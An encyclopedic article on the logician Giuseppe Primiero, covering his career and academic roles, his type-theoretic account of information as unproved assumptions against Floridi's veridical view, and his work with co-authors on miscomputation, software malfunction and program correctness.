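# Giuseppe Primiero: career and work in logic, the philosophy of computing and trustworthy AI

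## Education, posts and professional roles

Giuseppe Primiero, a logician and philosopher of computing, is professor of logic at the University of Milan. He first worked on the notion of information, then studied what it means for a computation to go wrong, and now works mostly on whether and when people should trust what AI systems produce.

Philosophers of computing question things that a working programmer can usually take for granted. They ask whether a program is the text on the screen, the method that text expresses, or the process that runs in the machine. They ask what makes a program correct, and whether a failure lies in the code, in the chip or in what somebody asked for. They also ask what sort of discipline computer science is, a question on which practitioners disagree. De Mol and Primiero (2015), in *When Logic Meets Engineering*, recall three rival definitions of the field: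 the study of computing machines, of the information those machines process, and of the algorithms that direct them. The dispute affects how people judge correctness. Someone who takes programs to be mathematics will want a proof, while an engineer will answer that the program has to run on a physical device, which can break even if the program has been proved correct.

### Palermo, Leiden and Ghent

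Primiero trained in philosophy, taking his first degree at the University of Palermo (1997–2001) with full marks and honours. He held an Erasmus grant at the Freie Universität Berlin in 2001. He did his doctorate at Palermo from 2002 to 2006 but, according to his CV, spent a good part of it abroad. He was at Leiden in 2003–2004, where he took a master's in philosophy in 2004, and in 2005 he was a visiting student at Stockholm, in both the philosophy and mathematics faculties. Stockholm was the university of Per Martin-Löf, who devised constructive type theory, a logic in which a proposition counts as true only when one can give a proof of it. Primiero based his first book, *Information and Knowledge* (2008), on that theory.

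After a postdoctoral year at Leiden in 2006, he moved to Ghent University's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science, where he stayed until 2013. Successive grants funded him, first from Palermo, then from Ghent's own research fund, then two in a row from the Research Foundation Flanders. He still taught philosophy or subjects close to it, with a survey of the philosophy of mathematics for five years and later a course on fuzzy sets, which allow degrees of membership.

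Primiero moved into computing through affiliated and visiting posts. From 2007 to 2012 he was an affiliated senior researcher of the Information Ethics Group, in Oxford's computing laboratory, and in 2011 he was a visiting fellow in both philosophy and computer science at the City University of New York. The Oxford group was Luciano Floridi's, and Floridi holds that information has to be true to count as information. In the abstract of a 2009 article, which the online directory PhilPeople reproduces, Primiero counts his own notion of information among those that reject this thesis.

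### A philosopher among computer scientists

In 2013 Middlesex University London hired Primiero as a lecturer in computing science. He became senior lecturer in 2014 and held that post until 2018. He had previously taught philosophers and logicians, but at Middlesex he worked in the computer science department and taught mostly ordinary computer science courses to future software developers. He taught programming and its mathematical foundations for all five years. He also taught databases for one year and Java for another, though his older English CV and his later Italian one give those two years in opposite order.

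From 2015 Primiero led a module on the history and philosophy of computing for the same undergraduates. He also sat on the steering committee of an archive project on LEO, a British business computer of the 1950s, and ran a doctoral scholarship in the history of computing, partly funded by the LEO Computer Society. He was second supervisor for Elisabetta Mori's doctorate in the history of computing, which she wrote at Middlesex between 2016 and 2020. He also continued to work in philosophy as a guest professor at Ghent until 2016.

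### Milan

In 2018 Primiero moved to Milan as associate professor of logic, returning to a philosophy department. He has taught logic to undergraduates there since. He brought his earlier teaching on computing into a course for master's students in philosophy, which was called "Philosophy of Computing and Information" for two years and has been called "Logic of Computation and Information" since 2020. His second book, *On the Foundations of Computing*, also came out in 2020.

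Primiero is now listed as a full professor on his staff page, University of Milan's *Primiero Giuseppe*, though both CVs still call him an associate professor. In May 2020 he obtained the national qualification required for full professorships in Italy. On 6 March 2024 the University of Milan issued a call for four full professorships, including one in logic and philosophy of science, and applications closed on 3 April. The selection notice, University of Milan's *Professore di I fascia* (2024), names Primiero as the winner. The appointment was in effect a promotion, because the university used a procedure that Italian law reserves for existing staff. It must have come after 3 April 2024, but neither the notice nor the staff page gives the exact date.

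Within the department, Primiero belongs to the research group LUCI (Logic, Uncertainty, Computation and Information), which was called the Logic Group Milano until 2021. The group announced its new name on its website on 11 October 2021, and in February 2022 it reported that it had joined TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI. LUCI has three permanent members, whose fields are listed on its *Members* page. Marcello D'Agostino works on the philosophy of logic and on bounded reasoning, the study of what can fairly be expected of a reasoner with limited time and memory. Another member works on probability and scientific inference from data. Primiero works on logical methods in AI, the philosophy of computation, and fair and trustworthy systems.

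LUCI Lab's research programme starts from the view that Frege, Russell and Hilbert narrowed logic to the study of mathematical proof, and that one of its offshoots, computer science, then changed the world. The group wants logicians to take their problems from present-day science and technology. Its central problem is what general standards should govern inference by people, institutions or machines when the premises are uncertain. Premises are uncertain for a doctor with a test result or a program that has learned from patchy data, whereas a mathematician proving a theorem can take the axioms as given.

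Primiero is also scientific director of PHILTECH, the department's research centre for the philosophy of technology, which is part of a department-wide project called Techne (2023–2028). The centre's work extends well beyond logic. PHILTECH's *Report of Activities 2025* (2026) covers funded projects on culinary recipes, digital self-portraits and the ethics of sexual communication. It also covers several projects that Primiero leads, including SMARTEST, on the simulation of probabilistic systems, and BRIO, on bias and opacity in AI, which ended in 2025. The centre has a small applied laboratory, where a master's student simulated random Boolean networks, which are made up of randomly connected on-off switches. Between March and July 2025, Primiero, Diletta Huyskes and Maria Sapignoli ran five online seminars called "Towards a Decolonized Artificial Intelligence", with speakers on humanitarian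 AI, labour in AI supply chains and the use of algorithms in migration control.

Primiero co-founded MIRAI, the department's spin-off company, and is its chief research officer, according to his *About me* page on the University of Milan's site.

He also heads a master's degree in Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. According to University of Milano-Bicocca's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Milano-Bicocca has run the degree jointly with the universities of Milan, the administrative seat, and Pavia since the academic year 2023/24. The degree takes two years and 120 credits, and is taught entirely in English. "Human-centered" means building systems that work alongside people and make up for their limits, whereas much earlier AI aimed to take over the task. Students follow one of three tracks, on AI in organisations, neuroscience or law. For 2026/27, University of Milan's *Human-Centered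 Artificial Intelligence* lists compulsory courses in machine learning, mathematics, the brain, human decision-making, and ethics and law, plus a programming workshop. "Logics for AI" is one of three courses from which students choose one, though applicants need some basic logic to be admitted.

### Building the history and philosophy of computing

In 2011 Primiero and Liesbeth De Mol, a researcher in the history and philosophy of logic and programming who is now at Lille, organised the first International Conference on the History and Philosophy of Computing at Ghent. Their reasons appear in Robin Hill's blog post *The Work and Inspiration of the Commission on the History and Philosophy of Computing*. Historians and philosophers of computing already had their own societies, and there was good work on the sociology, ethics and politics of computers. But the two communities had little contact,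 and few people in either would examine machine details, program code or logical calculi. De Mol and Primiero thought that computer scientists and engineers would have no reason to listen until somebody examined these technical subjects.

In a 2014 lecture at Stanford called *Let's not dumb down the history of computer science*, Donald Knuth, a founder of the study of algorithms, regretted that professional historians were neglecting technical content in favour of social and institutional history. In *When Logic Meets Engineering*, De Mol and Primiero extend the complaint to philosophers. Too many, in their view, either pick out appealing themes such as incompleteness or keep to non-technical questions, often ethical ones. They give the example of compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions. Nobody can say what part the logician Emil Post's formal systems played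 in compiler design without knowing how both work. The demand for technical knowledge is harder to defend for every kind of history, since a history of who was allowed access to a computer in 1960 may need very little of it.

The conference led to a permanent body, the Commission for the History and Philosophy of Computing, or HaPoC. It belongs to both divisions of the international union for the history and philosophy of science, one for historians and the other for logicians and philosophers. HaPoC holds its conference every two years and runs a separate series of symposia on programming. The eighth conference took place at Aachen in December 2025, and *Notes From the HaPoC 8 Conference* (Zurowski, Stéphanou and Gschwendtner, 2026) gives an idea of how the founders' plan has developed. There were talks on the start-up sounds of Apple and Microsoft machines, a computer club in communist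 Hungary, and the invention of the subroutine and of exception handling, which lets a program deal with events outside its normal course. Historians far outnumbered philosophers, but several of them were doing the kind of technical history whose absence Knuth had regretted.

De Mol was the founding president, and Primiero held the office later. His CV lists him as president from 2017 to the present, but he no longer holds the office. *Minutes and documents to the 2025 Ordinary Session of the General Assembly* (2026), from the historians' division, DHST, lists the presidents as Primiero (2019–2021), Gastaldi (2021–2023) and Borrelli (2023–2025), with Máté Szabó due to follow in December 2025. The list covers only presidents since the division's previous assembly, in 2021, so it does not rule out an earlier term, and the CV may well be right about 2017. The end date is more certain, because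 Primiero chaired the commission's general assembly at Zurich on 27 October 2021, according to the programme of HaPoC's *6th International Conference on the History and Philosophy of Computing* (2021), and was not on the council for 2023–2025.

Such turnover is normal at HaPoC. De Mol explains in *Call for nominations for the new HaPoC Council* that members choose ten councillors every two years, who then vote for a president-elect from among themselves. Primiero still took part in the commission's activities afterwards. HaPoC's *2024 Commission Activities Report* lists him as a speaker on negative trust at a symposium on computing and ignorance in Amsterdam in July 2024.

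He and De Mol also edited journal issues based on the early meetings, for *Philosophy & Technology* in 2014 and *History and Philosophy of Logic* in 2015. He co-led a French-funded project on the question "What is a program?". He also co-wrote the 2021 entry "The Philosophy of Computer Science" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* with Nicola Angius and Raymond Turner, according to the bibliography on Philosophie.ch's *Giuseppe Primiero* page.

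### Other societies and editorial work

Primiero was secretary general of the Association Computability in Europe from 2016 to 2024. The association is a society for researchers who study what machines can and cannot compute, in principle and in practice. It runs a conference series, a book series and the journal *Computability*, and HaPoC has a special interest group within it. The later CV stops at 2020, when his first term ended. The association's *Governance Structure of the Association* page dates that term to 2016–2020, and its *History of the Governance Structure* lists a second, from 2020 to 2024, under past officers. He also chaired the association's 2019 conference in Durham.

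The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) is the philosophers' society that De Mol and Primiero had in mind when they wrote of separate communities. It holds conferences on questions where computing and philosophy meet, and its *History* traces those questions through Turing's test for machine intelligence back to Leibniz's adding machine. Floridi was its president from 2006 to 2011. Primiero sat on its executive board from 2015 to 2018, though the older CV still lists the role as current. That CV also lists him as a current adviser to the company Soffos, but his university page now lists this work as past.

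Primiero is a founding member of the Society for the Philosophy of Information, a network for research into what information is and how it relates to knowledge. The later CV dates this to 2013 and the older one to 2006. The 2006 date is probably a mistake, because the older CV lists nearly the same sequence of years but puts the societies in a different order.

Primiero has been the editor for philosophy of computer science at *Philosophy & Technology*, a Springer journal, since 2014. Since 2013 he has also been main editor of the computing section of PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing sorted by subject specialists. His PhilPeople profile still lists PhilPapers editorships, but the only source for the *Philosophy & Technology* post is his CV, and that post may have ended since. In 2020 he joined the editorial committee of the *Giornale di Metafisica*, an Italian journal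 of metaphysics that had published one of his earliest articles, on the nature of metaphysical argument, in 2006.

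## Information in constructive type theory

From his doctorate through his first years at Ghent, Primiero worked on the difference between being told something and knowing it. A traveller who hears that the last train leaves at eleven can plan an evening around it without checking the timetable. In Primiero's terms, the traveller has information but not knowledge, and the information need not be true. He formulated the distinction in constructive type theory, where a claim to know something requires a proof.

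### Proofs, judgments and assumptions

Martin-Löf explains a proposition by saying what would count as a proof of it. To call the proposition true, one needs a method for producing a proof but need not have written the proof out. On the classical view, by contrast, a proposition is true or false whether or not anyone could find out.

The basic statement of the theory is a judgment of the form *a* : *A*, which reads "*a* is a proof of *A*", where *A* is a proposition. A proposition such as "36 is even" is only a content, which people can doubt, suppose or deny. Somebody who makes the judgment claims to know that content and must have the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* also distinguishes the proof of a proposition from the demonstration of a judgment, and calls this distinction fundamental. The proof is a mathematical object, such as a number or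 a function, that appears in the judgment itself. The demonstration is the reasoning by which someone comes to see that the judgment is correct.

Since proofs are objects, one can compute with them. A proof of "if *A* then *B*" is a function, or program, that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The theory is therefore also a programming language, with the unusual property that every program terminates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

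Even numbers give a small example. Let a proof that *n* is even be a number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* (leaving out the check of the equation itself). Then 3 proves that 6 is even:

3 : (6 is even)

Now suppose that *n* is some unspecified number, and assume that it is even. Let *x* stand for the proof nobody has yet supplied. Then *n* = 2*x*, so *n*² = 4*x*² = 2(2*x*²), and 2*x*² proves that *n*² is even:

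2*x*² : (*n*² is even), given *x* : (*n* is even)

Logicians call this a hypothetical or dependent judgment, and they call the list of assumptions after "given" its context. If *n* is 6, substituting 3 for *x* gives 18, which proves that 36 is even without relying on the assumption. One can also leave *n* unspecified and form the function that takes *x* to 2*x*². That function proves "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even", which no longer depends on the assumption either.

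One can also drop the proof and say simply that "36 is even" is true. In *Proceeding in Abstraction*, a history of logical abstraction from Plato to computer science, Primiero (2009) adopts a principle from the logicians Sambin and Valentini. They hold that forgetting a detail is legitimate in constructive mathematics as long as one can restore it at will. Here the detail is the number 18, which anyone who kept the working can recover.

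### Information as an unproved condition

Under the standard definition in the philosophy of information, information was any well-formed and meaningful data, true or not. *An Epistemic Constructive Definition of Information* (Primiero 2007) also doesn't require information to be true, but defines it relative to a particular agent's state of knowledge. Primiero first defines knowledge, writing that "Knowledge of the Truth amounts to the Existence of a Proof". He then defines an agent's informational state as "an interconnected collection of propositional contents" that meets three conditions: the agent accepts the contents "on the basis of their meaningfulness", the contents are "accessible from previously acquired information", and the agent can extend the collection both syntactically, with more data about concepts already in use, and semantically, with new concepts.

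Such a state holds two kinds of content. Presuppositions are declarations that a concept has a meaning. Before assuming that *n* is even, for example, one must know what would count as a proof of evenness. Assumptions are contents that the agent takes to be true without a proof. In the example, "*n* is even" is information and provides the condition under which one can judge that *n*² is even. Primiero describes having information as, roughly, "being in the condition of judging that".

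The same proposition can be knowledge for a mathematician who has proved it and information for a student who takes the mathematician's word. Trust in the source also matters. Primiero remarks that he would probably trust his grandmother's aching bones as much as the television weather forecast, because in his experience she is never wrong, while somebody else might trust neither.

Primiero describes four ways in which an informational state can change. In the first, an agent who has assumed that *n* is even assumes the same of another number *m*, which adds data but no new concept. In the second, the agent learns that *n* is 6 and replaces *x* by 3 in *n* = 2*x*. Knowledge then grows but, contrary to everyday usage, information shrinks, because information here consists of conditions still waiting for a proof. In the third, the agent takes on a new concept, such as "prime", with an assumption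 that uses it, which adds both data and a concept. In the fourth, the agent adds an assumption that contradicts the rest and no longer has a coherent base to reason from, which Primiero counts as a semantic loss.

The approach also avoids a familiar problem in epistemic logic, the logic of statements such as "Anna knows that *p*". In the usual systems, Anna automatically knows every logical consequence of what she knows, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. For Primiero, Anna knows only what she has a proof of. If she knows that 6 is even, she still has to work out that 36 is twice 18 before she knows that 36 is even. The usual notation also describes Anna's knowledge in the third person, whereas a person who asserts *a* : *A* makes a first-person claim. Primiero credits this contrast to Göran Sundholm, a philosopher of logic at Leiden.

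His treatment of contradictions is less convincing. He says they carry no information because they are meaningless. But in constructive type theory the absurd proposition is meaningful. It is the proposition with no proofs, and logicians need it to define negation. Even Primiero's own fourth operation involves an agent accepting a contradictory assumption. A better reason for saying that contradictions carry no information is that anything follows from them, which makes them useless as conditions for knowing one thing rather than another.

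### The book and the people behind it

In *Information and Knowledge*, Primiero (2008) applies the distinction to an older puzzle about logic. The conclusion of a valid inference seems to add nothing to the premises, yet people learn things from proofs. Primiero opens the book by presenting this as a conflict between the validity of inference and its utility. He traces the problem from Kant and Bolzano to the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, and bases his own solution on separating information from knowledge. This might help because someone who assumes, for example, that *n* is even already has everything needed to prove that *n*² is even, but does not have the proof until they construct it.

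The puzzle also appears in the full title of the Palermo thesis, *Information and knowledge* (Primiero, 2006). The thesis record names Leonardo Samonà, probably as supervisor.

The technical centre of the book is its third chapter, which a reader discusses in notes on nLab, a wiki for mathematics and related fields. Besides contexts, the chapter uses environments, which give values to the variables in a context. If the context is "*x* : (*n* is even)", an environment might set *x* = 3. Environments are the logical counterpart of computer memory. Martin-Löf brought the notion into type theory and attributed it to the computer scientist Peter Landin. According to the nLab notes, Primiero's interpretation draws partly on work by Borghuis, Kamareddine and Nederpelt, who had used type theory to model how people revise their beliefs. Primiero's logic thus drew on ideas from computing several years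 before he taught in a computer science department.

In *Proceeding in Abstraction*, Primiero thanks Sundholm, Martin-Löf, Maria van der Schaar and Bjørn Jespersen in connection with type theory, and Floridi, Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson and Patrick Allo in connection with information. He and Shahid Rahman edited a volume of essays for Sundholm, *Acts of Knowledge* (2009). According to the description on PhilPeople, the editors wanted contributions from people who had "worked, studied, collaborated and disagreed" with him. Primiero's chapter, listed at Philosophie.ch, is on epistemic modalities.

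### Must information be true?

Floridi (2007), in *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, holds that information must be true, defining it as "well-formed, meaningful and veridical data". On this view, false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman.

Floridi starts by counting every proposition as information, then removes those that lead to absurd results. He first removes tautologies, since nobody learns anything from hearing that a coin will land heads or tails. He then removes contradictions. On the usual measure, less probable statements carry more information, so a contradiction, with probability zero, would carry the most. This is the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, named after the two philosophers who first accepted the result. Finally, he rules out inconsistent collections of propositions, because otherwise one could enrich a database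 by storing a claim and later its denial.

That leaves statements that could be either true or false. To exclude the false ones, Floridi imagines that the last manuscript of an ancient work correctly gives the year Sextus Empiricus died, and that a copyist writes instead that Sextus was alive that year. In Floridi's view, information has been lost, although the copy has as many meaningful sentences as the original. But an opponent can reply that the copyist has replaced true information with false information. Only readers who already think that falsehoods do not count as information will find the example persuasive, so this last step, which separates Floridi from Primiero, is weaker than the earlier ones.

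Floridi and Primiero also built different logics. In Floridi's *The Logic of Being Informed* (2006), if somebody is informed that *p*, then *p* is true. Primiero's *An epistemic logic for becoming informed* (2009) drops that principle. It extends Sergei Artemov's logic of proofs, in which a formula for knowledge carries an explicit justification, by letting one justification depend on others. It then adds modal operators, which Primiero reads much as logicians read "it is provable that", according to the paper's summary on the mathematics portal MaRDI. Standard provability logic has no general rule leading from "it is provable that *p*" to *p*, so it is a natural model for information that may be false. Primiero describes the modal version of his logic as a weaker system that embeds into the logic of being informed.

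The titles suggest a way to reconcile the two views. Floridi distinguishes acquiring information from holding it and says that he is concerned only with holding it, while Primiero's logic is about acquiring it. This reconciles them only partly, because Primiero's 2007 definition covers both. Relations were still friendly. Floridi and Sequoiah-Grayson introduced the journal issue in which Primiero's article appeared, according to the contents list in Newsletter of Phenomenology's *Synthese 167 (2)* (2009).

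Suppose that the last train in fact left at ten. On Floridi's account, the traveller had only a false belief about the train all evening, never information, and discovers this on finding the platform empty. On Primiero's account, the traveller had information but not knowledge, and "I can stay for dinner" was a judgment under an assumption. The traveller can now reject the message as misinformation, which Primiero explicitly allows, and must then give up the conclusion too. The traveller can still maintain the conditional claim that there would have been time for dinner if the last train had left at eleven.

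Neither philosopher says that the traveller knew, but Floridi's verdict depends on a fact the traveller could not see at the dinner table, so it does little to explain the decision to stay. *Information and Veridicality* (2022) makes a related complaint, arguing that information cannot always be true if the notion is to help explain human cognition. It also denies that the Bar-Hillel–Carnap result is a real paradox, on the grounds that it looks like one only to people who, for example, equate "information" with "informativeness". The article supports Primiero's case against Floridi but does not show that information consists of unproved assumptions.

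That positive claim has its own difficulties. A mathematician may assume that a theorem is false in order to refute the assumption, and in type theory this looks the same as an assumption taken from a trusted witness, though presumably only the witness has provided information. Primiero's definition requires the agent to accept the content, but the notation doesn't mark the difference. It is also unclear what would count as a proof outside mathematics. If checking the timetable proves that the train leaves at eleven, a misprint can make this "knowledge" false. If it doesn't, the traveller may never know when a train leaves. Primiero partly answers this by granting that people can wrongly assert that something is true, but he gives no account of proof for everyday facts.

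There are few published responses, and the *Synthese* article has only nine citations in Scopus. Logicians have nonetheless kept trying to explain information through inference. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) introduces the "inferon", a unit of information defined by its role in reasoning, to replace a unit that logicians had defined through models of the world. It emphasizes correlations between parts of a system, whereas Primiero emphasized what one person accepts from another.

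### Keeping track of assumptions

The notation has proved useful even to readers who side with Floridi about the word "information". In the line 2*x*² : (*n*² is even), the *x* marks something the proof still needs, and the context specifies what it is. If *n* turns out to be 7, one can withdraw the conclusions that contain *x* without searching the whole argument for the fault, and the general rule about even numbers still holds. Primiero describes a context in computing terms, as "the load of needed data that is hidden to the user" and that one can call up again when required.

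He returned to the idea in a 2012 article on reasoning from open assumptions, and years later in TPTND, a proof system for checking the output of probabilistic programs. In each case, a proof system can record what a conclusion depends on, so anyone who doubts it can see which assumption to check.

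## Computational error and the correctness of programs

Computing systems depend on earlier decisions that their users cannot see, and when a system fails, someone has to work out which decision was wrong. Near the end of his time at Ghent, Primiero began to develop a general theory of such failures, which he and his co-authors call miscomputations and classify by where in the system they arise.

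### Levels of abstraction

Primiero built the theory on Floridi's method of levels of abstraction, in which one describes the same thing in several layers, each less detailed than the one below. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Primiero co-wrote, gives six levels for a computing system. It illustrates the first two with a phone app that blocks calls from call centres, and the example extends easily to the other four.

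| Level | In the call-blocking app |
|---|---|
| Intention | Customers want to stop getting calls from call centres |
| Specification | Keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming call against it, and block the call if the number is there |
| Algorithm | A method for searching the list, such as repeatedly halving a sorted list |
| Source code | The text of that method in a language such as Java or Python |
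| Machine code | The compiler's translation for one kind of processor |
| Execution | Electrical charges changing in a particular phone |

Each level is the standard for the one below it. The specification is correct if it captures what the customers wanted, the algorithm is correct if it meets the specification, and so on. There are usually many ways to meet a standard. For example, different algorithms can satisfy the same specification, and programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages.

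A specification may look just like a description of the finished app, but people use the two differently. If an app disagrees with its specification, programmers change the app, whereas forecasters change a weather model that disagrees with the weather. Raymond Turner, one of Primiero's co-authors on the entry, says that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". He grants that this is an idealisation, because developers also revise specifications that prove too expensive or don't match what the client meant.

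In a 2016 handbook chapter, Primiero connected the levels with his earlier work on information. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) summarise the result in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*. The intention has meaning and determines what counts as true for the level below. An instruction in source code, such as "add 1 to the counter", has meaning but is neither true nor false, only correct or incorrect relative to the algorithm. Machine code has syntax but no meaning of its own.

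### Four kinds of error

In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which the machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine gives the wrong answer. Primiero and the philosopher of computing Nir Fresco expanded this distinction into a taxonomy of four kinds of error in their article *Miscomputation* (2013).

A mistake is a conceptual error, typically a set of demands that contradict one another. For example, the customers might ask the app to block every unknown number and also to let through first-time callers. A failure is a material error, in which one level does not meet the requirements of a higher one. If the algorithm compared only the first eight digits of each number, it would block innocent callers and so fail the specification. An incomplete specification, such as one that left out the regular updates, would also be a failure.

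Slips occur in the source code. The programmer may break the language's grammar, for instance by leaving out a bracket, or its semantic rules, for instance by using a variable before giving it a value. Buda and colleagues find slips the least interesting of the four, since programming tools now detect them before the program runs. Finally, an operational malfunction is a hardware fault, such as when a cooling fan stops and the processor overheats.

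The classification helps to explain errors at the right level. If a program has a missing bracket, a detailed account of the circuits adds nothing useful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is less clear whether the classification also helps engineers. In *Understanding error rates in software engineering*, Horner and Symons (2019) compared a related taxonomy that Primiero published in 2014 with one drawn from engineering practice. They thought Primiero's might reduce errors more, since it is finer and rests on an explicit model of computation, but they called this an empirical question.

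The word "miscomputation" is also open to doubt. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, the machine adds correctly, and one could say that only the programmer has made a mistake.

### Can software malfunction?

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, accept much of that reasoning and argue that an individual copy of a program cannot malfunction. They first distinguish two ways ordinary artefacts go wrong. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact *misfunctions* when it does its job but has a harmful side effect that other things of its type avoid, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the user's hand. On this account, exhaust fumes don't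 make a petrol car misfunction if all comparable cars emit them.

Both definitions rely on comparison, and a copy of a program is compared with other copies. Suppose a program should compute *x* × *y* but the programmer has written *x* + *y*. Every copy adds, so none is less reliable than the rest. The fault lies in the design, and no copy has dysfunctioned. If one copy did behave worse than the others, perhaps because of a scratched disc, the fault would lie in the hardware, and the copy would still not have dysfunctioned.

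The argument about side effects is similar. In 2008, a patch for the game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, also the name of a file that Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues trace this to the engineers' choice of file name. All copies of the patch shared that name, so they argue that no copy misfunctioned, because there was no normal copy to compare with a bad one.

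They do allow that a whole program, as opposed to a copy, can misfunction in a loose sense. An example would be a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches from English to a right-to-left language and indents the text. One can compare it with a rival product that does not restart or, if there is no rival, with a possible program that meets the same requirements without the side effect. But they add that even this kind of misfunction always comes down to an error in design or specification.

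A compiler might also turn correct source code into a faulty program. Floridi and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the compiler, which is itself software, so the same analysis applies to it.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument rests on two outdated assumptions. One is *complete control*, the idea that engineers determine everything a machine does through the software they write. The other is *self-containedness*, the idea that a piece of software is a closed unit. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many other people's activities affect how it is made and run. A program may therefore perform badly without any hardware failure or design error. They also object that the original argument gives software engineers more responsibility than the makers of other artefacts.

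The point about control damages the claim about responsibility more than the claim about where faults lie, because a fault that nobody could have found may still be a fault in the design. Self-containedness is the harder problem, because two copies of a program can behave differently when their owners have installed different libraries or chosen different settings. Blaming another program, as in the compiler case, doesn't help if each program meets its own specification and only the combination goes wrong.

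Primiero, Buda and Manganini accept that the two assumptions no longer hold, but they think de Haas and Houkes merely move the blame to other engineers. In the EVE Online case, for instance, the blame falls on the Windows engineers, whose system should have blocked the file's deletion. Primiero and his coauthors propose giving up a more basic assumption of the 2015 argument, that the specification alone determines what counts as correct.

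### *On the Foundations of Computing*

Before taking that step, Primiero had given the specification a central place in his second book, *On the Foundations of Computing*, which combines a history of computing with philosophical analysis. The book addresses the old dispute over whether computer science is mathematics, engineering or an experimental science. According to *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science* (Angius and Symons 2025), Primiero's answer is that the discipline needs all three foundations, because different levels of a system call for different kinds of correctness.

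The mathematical foundation concerns the upper levels, where one can prove that an algorithm meets its specification. The book calls a program formally valid if there is no model in which its expressions are true and the specification is false. The engineering foundation concerns the whole system, including the machine, and so requires testing as well as proof. For the experimental foundation, Primiero discusses simulation and compares running an algorithm with testing a scientific hypothesis. One proposes the algorithm as a solution to a problem, implements it, and checks whether it solves the problem.

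Primiero partly agrees with both sides of a well-known dispute over whether programs can be proved correct. The computer scientist Tony Hoare argued in 1969 that they can, by mathematical reasoning alone. The philosopher James Fetzer replied in 1988 that such proofs cover only algorithms, since a running program also depends on a physical machine. Primiero holds that Hoare is right about the algorithm and Fetzer is right about the code and its execution.

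The book also gives a single definition of implementation. Earlier writers had mostly discussed how a program implements a specification. Primiero's definition lets any level implement any level above it, so a program can meet its specification and still fail to implement what the client wanted.

The journal *Global Philosophy* published a symposium on the book, with five commentaries:

- Nicola Angius argued that software testing cannot be purely experimental. A program may have infinitely many possible inputs, so testers have to select some, and they often use formal methods to do so.
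- Felice Cardone questioned a piece of the history. Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey assigned mathematical objects to the parts of a program mainly to describe them, he argued, and not to provide a standard of correctness.
- S. AbuMusab objected to the single definition of implementation. The book distinguishes correctness with respect to the specification, the algorithm and the execution, and AbuMusab thinks that each needs its own notion of implementation.
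- Curtis-Trudel (2023), in *Primiero on Physical Computation*, found the account of miscomputation unsatisfactory. The levels reflect a software engineer's view and lump together the several layers at which engineers design hardware, while some simple devices have their programs wired in and skip levels altogether.
- Dodig Crnkovic (2023), in *On the Foundations of Computing*, complained that the book neglects computation in physical and living systems, and wanted natural science as a further foundation.

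Curtis-Trudel's complaint about hardware is only partly fair to the wider theory. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry counts a wrong choice of logic gates as a mistake, so the taxonomy separates a badly designed chip from a broken one, though it cannot identify the layer of the chip where the designer went wrong. The objection from nature is more serious for anyone who wants a theory of all computation. Nobody specified what a brain should do, so it lacks the top levels, which provide the standard for calling anything an error. Angius and Symons defend the book's narrower scope by arguing that designers give artefacts their functions, whereas natural systems acquire theirs through causes such as evolution. But they add that engineers increasingly borrow from natural systems, which is a reason to look for a common theory.

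In *On the Foundations of Computing*, a reply with the same main title as his book, Primiero (2023) concedes that any attempt to settle the foundations of a science that is still developing will have limits. According to Angius and Symons, he treats the criticisms as pointers for future work and calls for new formal frameworks to cover malware, adversarial attacks and errors caused by bias. On AI, he suggests building a probabilistic model of a trained network and proving things about the model. Such a proof would apply to the network only as far as the model matches it, which has to be checked by experiment. Primiero accepts that, for AI systems, formal validity therefore reduces to experimental validity. This is a large concession because it leaves the mathematical foundation with little independent role in AI.

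### Users and the specification

Alessandro Buda, then a doctoral researcher in Pavia, and Primiero proposed their revision in *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts* (2024). The abstract on PhilPeople mentions practices, such as deviant uses and deliberately odd programming languages, that are hard to explain if the specification is independent of what people do with the system. Buda and Primiero therefore add user levels, each of which is the standpoint of one party that shapes or uses the system, such as a designer, a programmer, a compiler, a lawmaker or an end user. A privacy law, for example, can forbid a feature that is logically and physically possible.

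In this theory, the specification is a collection of all these parties' demands and no longer has authority over them. A system is correct when each party's use either conforms to the specification or could be added to it without contradiction. An unforeseen use can therefore become correct. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives Gmail's "resend" function as an example of a specification that grew out of earlier incorrect design or use.

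Buda and colleagues illustrate the change with two events from 2000. In Japan, Tatsuo Horiuchi retired and took up painting, but did not want to pay for brushes or graphics software, so he drew pictures in Excel, using its line tool to make shapes and its bucket tool to fill them. In Manila, 23-year-old Onel de Guzman could not afford an internet connection, so he wrote a virus to steal passwords. The virus arrived as an attachment to an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU", overwrote files and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It affected about a tenth of all computers connected to the internet.

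Under the older theory, Excel art and the virus are both misfunctions, because neither use was in a specification. Distinguishing levels of user lets one trace how each use developed. Both began as idiosyncratic uses and then spread, as Excel art became popular and other people sent out more than 25 variants of the virus. Experts then developed new drawing techniques and improved versions of the virus. Finally, Microsoft, the original designer, improved Excel's drawing tools and promoted the art, but blocked macros (small programs inside documents) in downloaded files by default.

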